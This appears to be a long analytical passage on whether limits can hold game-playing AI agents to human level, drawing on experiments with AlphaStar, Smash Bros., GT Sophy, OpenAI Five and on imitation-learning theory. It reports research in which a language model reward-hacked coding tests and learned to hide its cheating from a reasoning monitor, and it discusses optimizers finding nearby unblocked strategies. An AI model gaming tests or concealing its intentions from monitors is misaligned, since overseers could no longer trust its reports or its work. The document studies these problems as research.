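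The later study was a better test because the agents trained with a lag of 267 milliseconds and then played people. Adding the lag to the original agents' average response time of 258 milliseconds gives 525, close to the human average of 559, though training with the lag could have changed the agents' response time. DeepMind reports that the delayed agents and the humans tagged opponents about equally often, so the lag seems to have removed the agents' advantage in tagging. Strong human players still won only 21% of their games, and intermediate players won 12%. DeepMind's original tournament counted the best fifth of its participants as strong, so "strong" probably doesn't mean professional.

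The delayed agents picked up, captured and recovered flags more often than the humans did. This doesn't show that the advantage moved from tagging to flags, because DeepMind compared the delayed agents with people, not with agents that had no lag. In the 2018 tournament, a pair of the original agents already captured 16 more flags per game, on average, than a pair of humans. That advantage may have remained after the lag was added, and nothing DeepMind published shows that the lag increased it.

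The advantage also seems to have shrunk very little. Jaderberg and colleagues had two professional game testers play as a team against a pair of the original agents. After twelve hours of practice, the testers won 25% of games on randomly generated maps and drew 6.3%. DeepMind's "exploitability testers" won 30% against the delayed agents. Counting a draw as half a win, the first result puts the human team about 160 Elo points behind the agents. The second puts the exploitability testers about 150 points behind if there were no draws. These were separate studies, and the small difference could easily be chance.

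After six hours, the testers were consistently beating the original agents on one complex map that stayed the same from game to game. They had studied and mapped the agents' preferred routes, and they talked to each other during play so that they could carry the flag while avoiding those routes. When the map changed every game, they found no strategy that worked reliably. The agents had their full speed and accuracy in both tests, so fast reactions were not enough to beat opponents who had time to plan. The agents' advantage on new maps may have come partly from finding their way around faster than people could.

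The agents also had handicaps besides those imposed to make the match fair. They saw the game at a resolution of only 84 by 84 pixels and could turn at only two speeds. Humans made 17% of their tags at long range, compared with 0.5% for the agents. A fair estimate of the agents' advantage would account for these handicaps.

### AlphaStar under tighter and looser limits

Vinyals and colleagues varied only AlphaStar's limit of 22 actions in five seconds and trained a separate agent at each setting. They tightened the cap to as little as 10% of its usual value, doubled it, and removed it. They then rated the agents against a common set of test opponents. The last column below converts each rating into the chance of beating the agent with the standard cap.

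| Action limit | Actions per five seconds | Elo | Implied chance of beating the standard agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of standard | 2.2 | 1,145 | 9% |
| 25% | 5.5 | 1,419 | 33% |
| 50% | 11 | 1,536 | 49% |
| 100% | 22 | 1,540 | 50% |
| 200% | 44 | 1,411 | 32% |
| No limit | Unlimited | 1,392 | 30% |

Tight limits made the agent much weaker. But even at about two actions every five seconds, it was rated 542 points above the game's built-in "elite" bot, which implies that it would win about 96% of their games. It was also rated 209 points above the agent that only imitated people and had the full allowance. Good decisions can evidently make up for a lot of lost speed against opponents of that standard.

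Halving the standard limit lowered the agent's rating by only four points, too small a difference to be meaningful. AlphaStar might therefore have done almost as well on the online ladder with half the limit, which would weaken the suspicion that it won there through speed. The experiment did not test this, because it rated agents only against other agents, not against people.

Surprisingly, agents with looser limits were weaker. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that such agents may spend more of their training refining their control of individual units and less learning a variety of strategies. A cap on speed would then free training time for other abilities. They offer this only as a possibility, and their ratings don't measure how well each agent controlled its units or how varied its strategies were.

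An ideal optimizer could not do worse with a looser limit, because every policy that stays within 22 actions also stays within 44. If an agent allowed 44 actions performs worse than one restricted to 22, its training failed to find a better policy that the limit allowed.

This argument requires both agents to aim at the same score, and AlphaStar's training only roughly met that condition. In this experiment, each agent played half its games against its current self and half against its earlier versions. An agent with no limit therefore learned to beat other agents with no limit, but was tested against different opponents. It could have become very good at beating fast opponents that it never met in the test. The limit might therefore have helped by keeping the training games closer to the test games, even if training time was not scarce.

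Under either explanation, the cap probably improved something other than speed, because the agent with the standard limit was 148 points stronger than the agent with no limit against the same opponents, even though it was allowed fewer actions. This is the best evidence from games that a cap can strengthen an ability it doesn't limit. The gain in overall strength depends on imperfect training, though.

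As in the tests of human data, the agents played one race on one map after shortened training. They also trained without the specialized opponents that DeepMind used to expose weaknesses in the full version. DeepMind may also have tuned its training methods with the standard limit in force, which would favour the agent that kept it. Training the agents with looser limits for much longer would help explain their weakness. If they caught up, limited training would be the likely cause, and if they didn't, the mismatch between practice and test opponents would become more plausible.

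Vinyals and colleagues also measured how much using a camera weakened the agent, testing agents that only imitated people. Those with the camera beat the elite bot in 87% of games, and those without it won 96%. Because these agents had no reinforcement learning, they could not discover a way around the restriction, so the difference is how much the narrower view reduced performance before any such adaptation.

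### A fighting game at human reaction speed

A cap on reaction time had a larger effect in Super Smash Bros. Melee, a fighting game in which players try to knock each other off a platform. *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. Melee* (Firoiu, Whitney and Tenenbaum, 2017) describes an agent trained by playing old versions of itself. The agent read both characters' positions and movements directly from the game's memory. At two major tournaments, it played professionals who were willing to face it. The published results cover ten players ranked between 16th and 70th. The agent outscored each of them, with 65 knockouts to their 36 in total.

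This agent had practically no reaction delay, in a game that pushes human reaction time to its limits. A year later, *At Human Speed* (Firoiu, Ju and Tenenbaum, 2018) added a delay. Each action the agent chose entered a queue and took effect only after a fixed number of steps. As the delay grew, agents learned more slowly and scored lower. The same happened in five of six older Atari games, while the sixth gave mixed results.

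Because of the delay, the character may be jumping, falling or stunned by the time an action takes effect, and an attack that would have been right a fifth of a second earlier may be useless. The agent has access to its queue of pending actions, but it has to learn what to do for every combination of situation and queue. With 54 possible actions and six in the queue, there are 54⁶, or about 25 billion, possible queues for each situation.

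So the researchers gave the agent a second neural network, P, which predicts how the game will change after one action. Suppose the delay is d steps. Call the current situation x₀ and number the actions waiting in the queue from 1 to d, oldest first. The agent applies the prediction once for each waiting action:

xₖ = P(xₖ₋₁, action k), for k = 1, 2, …, d

After d repetitions, the agent has estimated the situation in which its next action will take effect, and it chooses the action for that situation. Firoiu and colleagues took the idea from human perception. People seem to see moving objects slightly ahead of where the latest signals from their eyes would place them, which helps them return a tennis serve despite slow reactions.

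Agents that predicted across the whole delay clearly beat agents that predicted across half of it or not at all. Against the game's own computer player, agents that predicted did slightly worse, probably because that opponent was easy to exploit and the extra network slowed training. The final test was a series of games against Professor Pro, the top player in the UK and 41st in the world.

| Reaction delay | Prediction | Days of training | Agent's wins | Agent's losses |
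|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 ms | None | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| 200 ms | Whole delay | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 233 ms | Whole delay | 10 | 2 | 5 |

With these delays, the agents no longer had an advantage over a top professional, whereas the 2017 agent had outscored the player then ranked 41st by eight knockouts to five. The comparison is rough because the training method changed along with the delay, and the two players may have differed in skill. But it suggests that one cap, set at what the researchers considered the fastest plausible level for a person, was enough to remove the agent's lead.

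This counts against the view that an optimizer always wins through whatever the designer left uncapped. The delayed agents could still act 1,800 times a minute, several times as often as a StarCraft professional, and still had exact information about both characters, but these advantages were not enough. A high action rate may be worth little in a fighting game when every action is based on old information. If so, the cap on reaction time also reduced the value of the agents' other advantages.

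Prediction may have recovered part of what the delay took away. It is close to the nearest substitute for fast reactions, since it lets an agent respond to an event before it could have seen it. However, the researchers built prediction in. The agent without it trained for a week and lost every game, so its training had apparently not found an equally good substitute. The evidence from Professor Pro is weak, because even if prediction had made no difference at 200 milliseconds, there would be about a 15% chance that the agent with it would get all three wins in those 14 games. The matches between agents are stronger evidence.

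Firoiu and colleagues expected further work to produce agents that beat the best humans at human reaction speeds. Their result shows what 2018 methods could do after a few days of training. A stronger optimizer might win under the same delay, either by predicting opponents better or through some ability these agents never developed.

### GT Sophy and the value of precise control

GT Sophy is an agent that Sony's AI division trained to drive in Gran Turismo Sport, a realistic racing game. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) describes how it won time trials in July 2021 against three of the world's best players, who each drove alone and tried to beat its time on one track. GT Sophy lost a team race against four top Japanese players that month by 86 points to 70, and won the rematch in October by 104 to 52.

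GT Sophy normally responds within about 23 to 30 milliseconds. To test how much this mattered, the researchers retrained it with its perception delayed by 100, 200 and 250 milliseconds. All three versions still beat the best human lap time. The result is more impressive because the test was on Maggiore, the track where GT Sophy's lead over human drivers was smallest. Its margin there in the July time trials was only 0.217 seconds, compared with more than 1.5 seconds on each of the other two tracks.

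Wurman and colleagues report that the delayed versions of GT Sophy stayed ahead of people, but not by how much, so the lead may have shrunk. They also did not test the delays in a race. A driver alone on a track meets few surprises, and GT Sophy received the shape of the next six seconds of road, so it could steer and brake for a corner long before reaching it. In a crowded race, other cars brake early or change direction without warning, and a quarter-second delay could matter much more.

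GT Sophy's action rate gave it no advantage over human drivers. It changed its controls ten times a second, and rates up to 60 times a second brought no substantial gain. The game reads human drivers' wheels and pedals 60 times a second. A cap on actions per minute set at a human level would have changed nothing.

Several of GT Sophy's other advantages had no cap. It received the exact coordinates of the track's edges and the load and slip angle of each tyre. In races, it could detect cars behind it as clearly as those in front. People had some advantages too, since they could change gears, adjust the traction control and see the kerbs beyond the edge of the track.

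Part of GT Sophy's lead came from ideas that people could copy. Emily Jones, one of the time-trial drivers, noticed that the agent braked earlier than Jones did for one corner but left it faster, and concluded that the agent's approach was better. Valerio Gallo, who had seen a recording of GT Sophy's car on the track, lost the Maggiore trial with a lap of 114.466 seconds. Gallo later lapped in 114.181 seconds, faster than the agent's winning lap, although more practice could also explain the improvement.

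Other parts seem harder to copy. When Igor Fraga tried to follow GT Sophy around another track, the agent gained most in the hardest corners. Fraga often caught up a little by braking later but then could not take the corner as fast. GT Sophy may have had finer control of the car near the limit of its grip, which better information about the tyres would help. Its strategy was poor, though. It took the first chance to overtake on a straight, even when the opponent would have room to pass it again. The advantage that remained with the delay therefore probably came from driving skill, including some superhuman precision, rather than racing strategy.

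GT Sophy's developers had a different problem when they tried to make it observe racing etiquette. Human judges decide whether to penalize a driver for a collision based on who was at fault. The developers tried to penalize the agent only for collisions that were its fault, but test drivers and judges found the resulting agents much too aggressive. Their rules evidently left out much of what racing counts as fault. They settled on penalizing every collision regardless of fault, with an extra penalty for the worst kinds. On the fastest track, however, simply increasing the penalty made the agent timid.

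### Teamwork in OpenAI Five

OpenAI Five's agents played Dota 2, a game in which two teams of five fight to destroy each other's base. In 2018, OpenAI slowed the agents' reactions from 80 milliseconds to 200, closer to a person's. It saw no evidence that this changed how they played, and attributed their strength more to teamwork and coordination than to reflexes. OpenAI Five later defeated a team of professionals and, according to Vinyals and colleagues, 99.4% of the people who played it online.

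If OpenAI was right that coordination was the main advantage, that advantage remained. Five agents that train together can learn what to expect from one another, and a reaction delay of a fifth of a second does little to change that. But OpenAI kept training the agents during this period, so improvement elsewhere could have hidden some harm from the slower reactions. The matches also used simplified rules with a restricted set of characters, and the agents did not have to look at the map through a camera. Coordination was one of several abilities the caps didn't limit, and the results don't show how much each contributed.

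### Fishing boats, exported cars and hidden shortcuts

People and companies also respond to limits, sometimes in ways that are easier to see. In 1969, the Canadian government began to restrict the number of boats licensed to catch salmon off British Columbia, to prevent excess fishing capacity. Owners replaced small boats with larger ones that could catch more. The government then restricted the size of replacement boats, but owners could still buy better engines and fishing gear.

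The number of boats was only a rough measure of what the government wanted to control. Each owner gained by catching salmon before the others did, and a limit on boats left that incentive in place. Larger vessels were a close substitute for more vessels, so this case resembles Yudkowsky's sequence of patches more than any of the game experiments do. It is less clear how much of the investment the limit caused, because salmon prices rose in the early 1970s, which would have encouraged owners to invest anyway. Owners could borrow money when they expected higher profits, whereas an agent in training usually has a fixed amount of computing power to divide among its abilities.

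Japan's limits on car exports to the United States, which began in 1981, capped the number of cars but not their value. The economist Robert Feenstra found that the quality of the cars rose, with manufacturers sending larger, more powerful and better-equipped models. He estimated how much buyers valued features such as size and engine power to separate improvements in the cars from a rise in price alone.

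A limit on the number of cars sold favours better cars. Suppose a basic model sells for $5,000 and a luxury model for $8,000, and scarcity adds $1,000 to each price. The luxury model now costs 50% more than the basic one instead of 60% more, so some buyers will switch to it. A manufacturer that may sell only a fixed number of cars also has a reason to sell the models that earn the most per car. The limit reduced the number of cars, as intended, but the quality of each car was unrestricted and increased. Changes in fuel prices and American tastes could also have favoured larger cars, and quality might have risen somewhat without any limit.

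Both cases support the idea that a cap can shift effort to whatever it leaves free, but neither shows that the shift fully makes up for what the cap took away, or that the same must happen in a game. Boat owners and car makers already knew that size and quality could earn them money, whereas an agent has to discover its substitutes during training. The Smash Bros. agent without a prediction network never found one good enough.

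A later example also used reinforcement learning, the kind of training that game-playing agents undergo. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) trained a language model this way on coding tasks. The model could sometimes cheat by making the tests pass without solving the problem. A second model read its written reasoning, and the researchers penalized the first model when that reasoning revealed a plan to cheat. With enough training, the first model learned to hide its intentions and still cheated often.

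The new behaviour was nearly the same as the penalized one, since the model could cheat in the same way and leave its plan out of its written reasoning. This makes the case a better example of the nearest unblocked strategy than AlphaStar, where a limit on speed seems to have improved a quite different part of its play. However, the penalty applied to what the model wrote about cheating rather than to an ability, so the model could avoid it and keep all the reward from cheating.

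## Whether a finite list of human limits can be complete

Each of these experiments tested a single list of limits, usually just one or two. Some agents lost their lead and others kept it, but none of the results shows whether a longer list could remove the advantage of every agent, including agents not yet built. The answer depends on what a complete list would have to achieve.

### What "complete" could mean

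A list of caps is complete for one objective, such as winning at StarCraft, if no policy that obeys the caps scores higher on that objective than people do. It is complete for every objective if this holds whatever the agent is trying to achieve. It is complete within a tolerance if the agent's remaining lead cannot exceed a stated size. A tournament organizer might accept a lead of 50 Elo points, which gives the agent a 57% chance of winning.

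Ho, Gupta and Ermon (2016), in *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization*, measure how far an imitator falls short of the expert it copies, using whichever objective in a given class makes the shortfall largest. The same idea in reverse gives an agent's largest lead over people:

largest lead = max over J in C of [J(π) − J(human)]

C is the class of objectives, and J(π) is the agent's score on one of them. If winning is the only objective in C, the largest lead is the agent's residual advantage in the game.

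If C contains every objective, the agent has no lead only if it behaves exactly as people do, taking each action in each situation as often as they do over an equal number of steps. If it takes some action in some situation more often than people, it has a lead on an objective that rewards only that action in that situation. If there is no action it takes more often in any situation, there is none it takes less often either, because the agent and people take the same total number of actions.

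In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) derive the same requirement differently and note that it takes one constraint for every combination of situation and action. A computer game has finitely many combinations, so a finite list that is complete for every objective exists. But AlphaStar has about 10²⁶ possible choices at each step, so nobody could write the list down. Ho and Ermon also note that recordings miss most combinations in a large environment, so nobody could fill in the list from them. An agent that matched the recordings exactly could never do anything they left out.

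A designer therefore has to settle for a list that is complete for one objective, within a tolerance.

### Seven dimensions of fairness

The most systematic list of differences between human and artificial players comes from Canaan and colleagues, who name seven dimensions of fairness.

| Dimension | What both sides would need to share |
|---|---|
| Input | The same information in the same form, perhaps even the eye's blind spot and blurred edges |
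| Output | The same actions, speed and precision |
| Experience | The same amount of practice, under the same conditions |
| Knowledge | The same information compiled by others, such as books of chess openings |
| Compute | The same processing power |
| Psychology | The same exposure to fear, joy and fatigue |
| Common sense | The same general knowledge, such as that dragons are dangerous and coins worth collecting |

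Some of these would be very hard to cap. Processing power could be measured by energy use, but it is hard to tell how much of a human player's energy goes into the game rather than into staying alive. A designer could imitate nerves by adding errors at stressful moments, but Canaan and colleagues object that this would defeat the purpose of building the best possible player. People currently have more common sense than agents, so equalizing it would make the agent stronger.

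The dimensions also overlap. MaNa's fastest bursts of actions against AlphaStar came outside battle, so his hands could move faster than they did in combat. His combat speed may have depended largely on how quickly he could decide what to do. If so, capping an agent's action rate copies one effect of slow human thinking without slowing the agent's own thinking.

Canaan and colleagues call their taxonomy non-exhaustive. They built it from complaints about past contests, so a new kind of agent could add an eighth dimension. They conclude that a completely fair contest requires a system "essentially equivalent to a flesh and blood human", with a full history of human experiences.

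A system that matched a person in every respect would have no inhuman advantage, but Canaan and colleagues don't show that fairness requires one. It would require one only if every difference between a person and a machine affected the contest, and they accept that some dimensions matter less in some games. For instance, AlphaGo needed a human assistant to place its stones, and they doubt that a robotic arm would have made the match any fairer. Differences can also offset each other, as when the Capture the Flag agents combined fast reactions with blurry vision.

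If complete fairness means equality on all seven dimensions, even those that don't affect the result, the conclusion follows almost by definition. But two people rarely have equal experience or knowledge, so most human contests would also be unfair by this definition. Their organizers usually regulate only input and output, and treat the other differences as part of a player's skill.

Their argument better supports another of their claims, that success in one game cannot establish human-level intelligence because games and agents vary so much. Establishing that would require something close to a list of human limits that is complete for every objective, whereas the organizer of a single StarCraft match needs much less.

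### Different play behind the same figures

One argument against short lists is that a few summary figures leave most of an agent's behaviour open. Suppose two players have these action rates, in actions per minute, over a six-minute match:

| Minute | What is happening | Player A | Player B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Building a base | 150 | 500 |
| 2 | Building a base | 150 | 150 |
| 3 | Scouting | 150 | 150 |
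| 4 | Building an army | 150 | 150 |
| 5 | Deciding battle | 500 | 150 |
| 6 | Rebuilding | 100 | 100 |
| | **Average** | **200** | **200** |
| | **Peak** | **500** | **500** |

Player A gives more than three times as many commands in the battle, while Player B's burst comes when little is happening. Any cap on average or peak speed that allows one player also allows the other. Capping the median or the standard deviation would not help either, because both columns contain the same six numbers in a different order. AlphaStar's speed in its December 2018 battles went unnoticed at first for much the same reason.

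A cap on speed during battles would distinguish between these two players, but it would allow two other players who differ in when they act within the battle or in what their commands achieve.

*Same Stats, Different Graphs* (Matejka and Fitzmaurice, 2017) shows how easily an optimizer can use this kind of freedom. Its program starts with 182 points on a graph and repeatedly moves some of them slightly at random. It rejects any change that alters, to two decimal places, the average horizontal or vertical position, the spread in either direction, or the correlation between horizontal and vertical position. Among the remaining changes, it favours those that bring the points closer to a chosen shape. After 200,000 rounds, which took about ten minutes on a laptop, the points formed the new shape and all five statistics were the same to two decimal places.

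The method also worked with the medians and other statistics held fixed instead. This is not surprising, because 182 points have 364 coordinates, and fixing five statistics leaves roughly 359 degrees of freedom. A StarCraft match offers even more freedom. Thompson, Blair and colleagues (2013), in *Video Game Telemetry as a Critical Tool*, counted an average of 1,635 moves per player per game.

Stricter requirements leave less room for variation. When Matejka and Fitzmaurice required the full distribution of positions along each axis to stay close to the original, the graph kept a similar shape. Variation also doesn't necessarily help the agent, since most ways of rearranging 1,635 moves would lose the match. So the argument shows that a few summary figures cannot make an agent human-like, but it doesn't show that an agent within them must have an advantage.

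The main results of Thompson and colleagues suggest that it would be hard to choose what to cap. The researchers measured 15 variables in games by 3,360 players, from beginners to professionals, and tested how well these distinguished players two leagues apart. Twelve variables helped in at least one of five comparisons, but only six helped in all of them. The rate at which players produced workers mattered in the lower leagues but did not help to distinguish professionals from Diamond league players, probably because good players do it automatically. A designer who studied average players could therefore cap the wrong things for a match against professionals.

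Even all 15 variables together left a lot unexplained. Predictions based on them were right 81% of the time when the choice was between Platinum and Masters, compared with 57% for always guessing the larger group. Some of the errors must come from having only one game per player and from the leagues, which reflect skill imperfectly.

### Combinations that no person has

Another argument concerns how caps combine. Suppose a designer caps five abilities separately, each at a level that only 1% of players reach. The agent may then reach all five levels at once. If the abilities are independent, the share of players who can do the same is:

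0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000000001

That is one in ten billion, so probably nobody alive can do it. Every cap is within human limits, but the combination is not.

Abilities are rarely independent, though. People who practise a lot tend to become both faster and more accurate, and this correlation makes the combination much less rare. The middle row below assumes that each ability follows a bell curve.

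| Relation between the five abilities | Share of players who reach all five caps |
|---|---|
| Independent | 1 in 10 billion |
| Correlation of 0.5 between every pair | About 1 in 13,000 |
| Perfect correlation | 1 in 100 |

With a correlation of 0.5, about 75 of a game's million players would reach all five caps. The agent would then resemble a rare champion, and many organizers would accept that.

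Outside games, Gignac used simulated data in *The number of exceptional people* to estimate how many people excel in intelligence, conscientiousness and emotional stability together, and found fewer than 85 per million. The correlations between the traits were −0.03, 0.07 and 0.42, and only the last, between conscientiousness and emotional stability, is large. Gignac also found that 16.3% of people are above average on all three traits, compared with 12.5% if the traits were independent, so weak correlations raise that share only a little. Skills that players develop through the same practice are probably more closely related than these traits, but nobody has measured this for a typical set of caps.

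Correlation across players can also hide a trade-off within each player. People generally aim less accurately when they move faster. The best players may be faster and more accurate than everyone else and still be unable to make their fastest movement and most accurate shot at the same time. A player could reach all five caps during a match but never reach two of them in the same second, while an agent could stay at all five throughout.

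As a list of limits grows, people may be able to achieve a smaller share of the combinations it permits. If two pairs of limits form the sides of a square, and the combinations people can achieve form a circle that just touches all four sides, the circle fills 79% of the square. The equivalent shape fills 16% of the space inside five pairs of limits and 0.25% inside ten.

A designer can respond with joint caps, such as allowing less accuracy as speed rises. Joint caps can also go on a finite list, so the argument is stronger against separate caps than against finite lists in general. But 20 abilities form 190 pairs, and limits on pairs can still miss a combination of three. An easier remedy is to take every cap from one player's performance in one match. Then at least one person has reached every cap in the same match, though perhaps not at the same moment.

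### Where a short list is enough

In a very small domain, the designer can check everything. Two players can fill the nine squares of noughts and crosses in at most 362,880 orders, and a computer can examine every one. That check would show that a person who plays correctly never loses, so no optimizer can have an advantage over that person, even without caps.

In larger domains, a list can still be enough if the objective depends only on what is listed. Abbeel and Ng proved this in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004), while studying how a machine could learn a task by watching an expert. They considered tasks like driving, where people can name what matters, such as collisions and lane choice, but can't say exactly how much each one matters.

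Their method describes each situation s by k features, φ₁(s) to φₖ(s), each between 0 and 1. It assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of these features:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

The weights w are unknown, but their sizes add up to at most 1. A policy's feature expectations, μ(π), are the average totals of each feature over a run, with later steps counting for less:

μ(π) = E[φ(s₀) + γφ(s₁) + γ²φ(s₂) + …]

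Here γ is a number just below 1 that sets how quickly later steps lose importance. Because the reward is a weighted sum of the features, a policy's total score V(π) is the same weighted sum of their totals, or w·μ(π). If the agent's feature expectations are within a distance ε of the expert's, then:

|V(π) − V(expert)| = |w·(μ(π) − μ(expert))| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ(expert)‖ ≤ ε

The double bars mean the length of a list of numbers, treated as an arrow in space. The first inequality holds because the dot product of two arrows is never larger than the product of their lengths, and the second holds because the length of w is at most 1. The agent's score is therefore within ε of the expert's for every possible set of weights. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that the designer can get this guarantee without discovering the expert's true reward.

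Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, consider it a drawback that Abbeel and Ng's bound works in both directions, since an agent that matches a poor expert will do almost as badly. Their method removes the upper limit by using knowledge of which features are good to find a policy that may be much better than the expert's. For someone trying to hold an agent to human level, however, the upper limit is the useful half of the bound.

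Caps alone can provide that upper limit if it is also true that no listed feature has a negative weight. When the caps keep the agent's total for each feature at or below the human level, each term in its score is at most the matching human term, so its whole score is at most the human score. For a harmful feature, such as collisions, the designer also needs to set a minimum, or the agent could gain an advantage by crashing less often than people.

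The guarantee weakens as unlisted factors affect the reward more. Abbeel and Ng call this graceful degradation because the possible error grows in proportion to the part of the reward that the features miss. If unlisted factors can change the reward by up to ρ at each step, they can widen the gap by up to 2ρ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99 and ρ = 0.05, the gap could grow by up to 10 on a scale where the highest possible score is 100. A strong optimizer whose model includes those factors would search for policies that gain the most from them.

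The same number of accurate attacks can win or lose a StarCraft match depending on when and where a player makes them. Victory is therefore not a weighted sum of action rate, reaction delay and accuracy, and factors missing from the list can decide the result.

Even when the bound holds, it limits only the agent's score, not its behaviour. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) points out that different policies can have the same feature expectations. In one of Abbeel and Ng's driving tests, the demonstrator tried to hit as many cars as possible. The learned driver collided about as often, but spent roughly 32% of its time in the middle lane, compared with 47% for the demonstrator. Ho and Ermon note that short feature lists generally fail to reproduce an expert's behaviour unless the features are chosen very carefully.

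*Matching Multiple Experts* (Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr, 2026) gives a more extreme example, a cooperative game with two players and three situations. The players can follow either of two strategies and spend exactly a third of their time in each situation. With one strategy they gain an average of two-thirds of a point per step, and with the other they lose an average of one point, because the reward depends on both the situation and the players' actions. The two strategies would look identical under a list that described only situations.

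Bergerault and colleagues also show that even if an agent matches the experts' actions in every situation they reached, its behaviour elsewhere remains undetermined, and an opponent who adapts can steer the game there. They worry that the agent will play badly in those situations. It might also play inhumanly well, which matters to a designer concerned with human limits, and recordings of ordinary matches would contain no human play from those situations to compare it with.

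Longer lists also require more data. Abbeel and Ng give a formula for how many demonstrations are enough to guarantee a given accuracy. Coming within a tenth of the largest possible score with 95% confidence takes about 12,000 demonstrations for 10 features and about 166,000 for 100. These estimates are conservative, and their driving agents learned each style from a single two-minute demonstration.

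The simplest complete list has one item, a cap on the result itself. If the agent may win no more than half its games against a given group of people, it has no advantage over them in winning, however it plays. A website that wants evenly matched opponents may need nothing else. But such a cap makes a contest pointless, and it doesn't make the play human-like, as the weakened chess engines showed. The agent could outplay its opponent in every game and then resign half of them. A win rate is also an average, so the agent could meet the cap by beating all the strong players and losing to all the weak ones.

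### Lists that grow

A designer who can't write a complete list at the start could keep adding to it. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, proposes that the AI work out the general rule behind the additions. Some learning of this kind is unavoidable. Armstrong notes that even a ban on breaking white vases has to cover every time, place and kind of lighting, and nobody would list those separately.

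A commenter on Armstrong's post gives the example of Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's program that devised strategies for a naval wargame. The patches in this case were changes to the game's rules, and according to the commenter, Eurisko several times found a nearby strategy that the new rules allowed. It treated each rule as a fixed boundary, as an agent under caps does, and did not try to infer what the organizers wanted.

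Another commenter suggests that an agent might avoid this pattern if it is uncertain exactly what its designer penalizes and expects similar actions to receive similar penalties. Actions close to a forbidden one would then be risky. Such an agent would treat a cap of 22 actions in five seconds as evidence about what people can do, and might avoid sending all 22 in one second even though the cap allows it. The commenter doesn't know whether this would still work for much more capable systems.

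The uncertainty helps most with limits that closely resemble a known one. For less similar limits, Armstrong also asks whether the AI might learn to manipulate people instead. A game designer could test whether an agent infers such a limit by leaving one off the list. For example, the designer could give the agent limits on speed, delay and aim, then check whether it also stops controlling widely separated parts of the map at once. If it doesn't, there would be little reason to trust it to respect limits that nobody has thought of.

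A third commenter argues that the examples are too narrow. A child who breaks a white vase while sweeping a shop doesn't conclude that breaking blue vases is acceptable, and a good teacher might show the child a safer way to sweep. The equivalent for a game agent would be to teach it a human way of playing instead of adding another limit.

### Listing what is permitted

The main benefit of Arbital's alternative, a list of permitted strategies, is that an omission only stops the agent from doing something acceptable, rather than letting it do something inhuman, as an omission from a list of forbidden behaviour would. An organizer could start with a short list and extend it whenever the agent plays too poorly, without risking an unfair win.

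A list of what the agent may do works only if each item is narrow. "Attack with Stalkers" is a strategy that people use, but permitting it would also permit AlphaStar's superhuman control of individual Stalkers. The designer would have to permit particular sequences of commands, with human timing.

Narrow items create a different problem, because the agent can still combine them. If it can choose among 100 short routines and uses 50 in a match, there are 100⁵⁰, or 10¹⁰⁰, possible sequences. People have played almost none of them, and some might give the agent an advantage that no single routine would. Separate caps have the same problem, since each part of the agent's play can be within human limits when the combination is not.

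Allowing the agent only to replay complete recorded matches would prevent such combinations, but the agent could then no longer respond to its opponent. Abbeel and Ng make the same point about driving, where following an expert's exact path fails because the traffic is different each time. They also tested a program that copied the expert's action wherever it had seen the expert. Because it acted at random everywhere else, it needed far more demonstrations than their own method to approach the expert's performance on a grid of 16,384 cells.

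A list of permitted play would also exclude good ideas that nobody has had yet. AlphaGo's move 37 would probably not have been on such a list, and neither would any strategy that people could learn from an agent and then use themselves.

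## Whether closeness to human behaviour survives strong optimization

A designer who cannot list everything an agent may do can instead penalize it for departing from a human reference policy. That policy assigns a probability to every way of playing, so the penalty also covers combinations nobody thought to list. But an optimizer will depart from the policy where doing so helps most, as far as the penalty allows. How far the agent gets from human play depends on how the designer measures closeness and how well the reference policy represents people.

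### Closeness at each step and over a whole match

KL divergence computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. If people do something with probability p and an agent always does it, the agent's divergence from them is at least ln(1/p) nats. An agent that always does what people do once in 1,000 tries therefore diverges from them by at least ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, interpret the divergence as the evidence an observer should expect to gather that the agent, rather than the reference policy, is acting. On that reading, 6.9 nats corresponds to odds of 1,000 to 1.

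An agent that always chooses from the best tenth of the choices people make plays at a level nobody reaches, even though no single choice looks inhuman. A person chooses that well one time in ten, so the agent is never more than ten times as likely as a person to make a given choice. Each choice adds ln 10, or about 2.3 nats, to the agent's divergence from human behaviour, for a total of 2,300 nats over 1,000 steps. If each choice were independent of the last, a person would make 1,000 such choices in a row with probability 1 in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

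The divergence over a whole match is the expected sum of the divergences at each step, so a designer can limit either. A limit of 2.3 nats per step would allow everything this agent does. A limit of 6.9 nats for the whole match would allow only three choices that each diverge by 2.3 nats, and the agent would have to make the other 997 as the reference policy does.

Much smaller allowances add up too. If people choose equally often between two options, an agent that picks one of them 57% of the time diverges from human behaviour by about 0.01 nats. At that rate per move, the divergence would total about 16 nats over a StarCraft match with 1,635 moves per player, the average in one large sample. That total would let an agent always play in a style that people show in one match in 13 million.

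A penalty on total divergence from the reference policy works much like a budget. If a win scores +1 and a loss −1, an agent can gain at most 2 points by departing from the reference policy, so a penalty of 0.1 points per nat keeps an ideal optimizer's divergence within 20 nats, however long the match lasts. A penalty of 0.001 raises the limit to 2,000 nats, which restrains the agent very little.

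Even a tight limit on divergence from the reference policy does more to keep an agent's play human-like than to keep its results human-level. If the reference policy beats a certain opponent half the time, winning every match could require a divergence of as little as ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The agent would play as people do in the matches they win. The actual divergence would be higher because the agent can't control its opponent's mistakes, but a limit of a few nats might still allow a very one-sided contest.

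### Rare events and extreme rewards

KL divergence is an average over matches, so an agent can also save its budget for a few of them. If people do something with probability p and the agent does it with probability a, its divergence is at least:

a ln(a/p) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − p))

If people do something in one match in a billion, a budget of 6.9 nats allows the agent to do it in more than a third of its matches.

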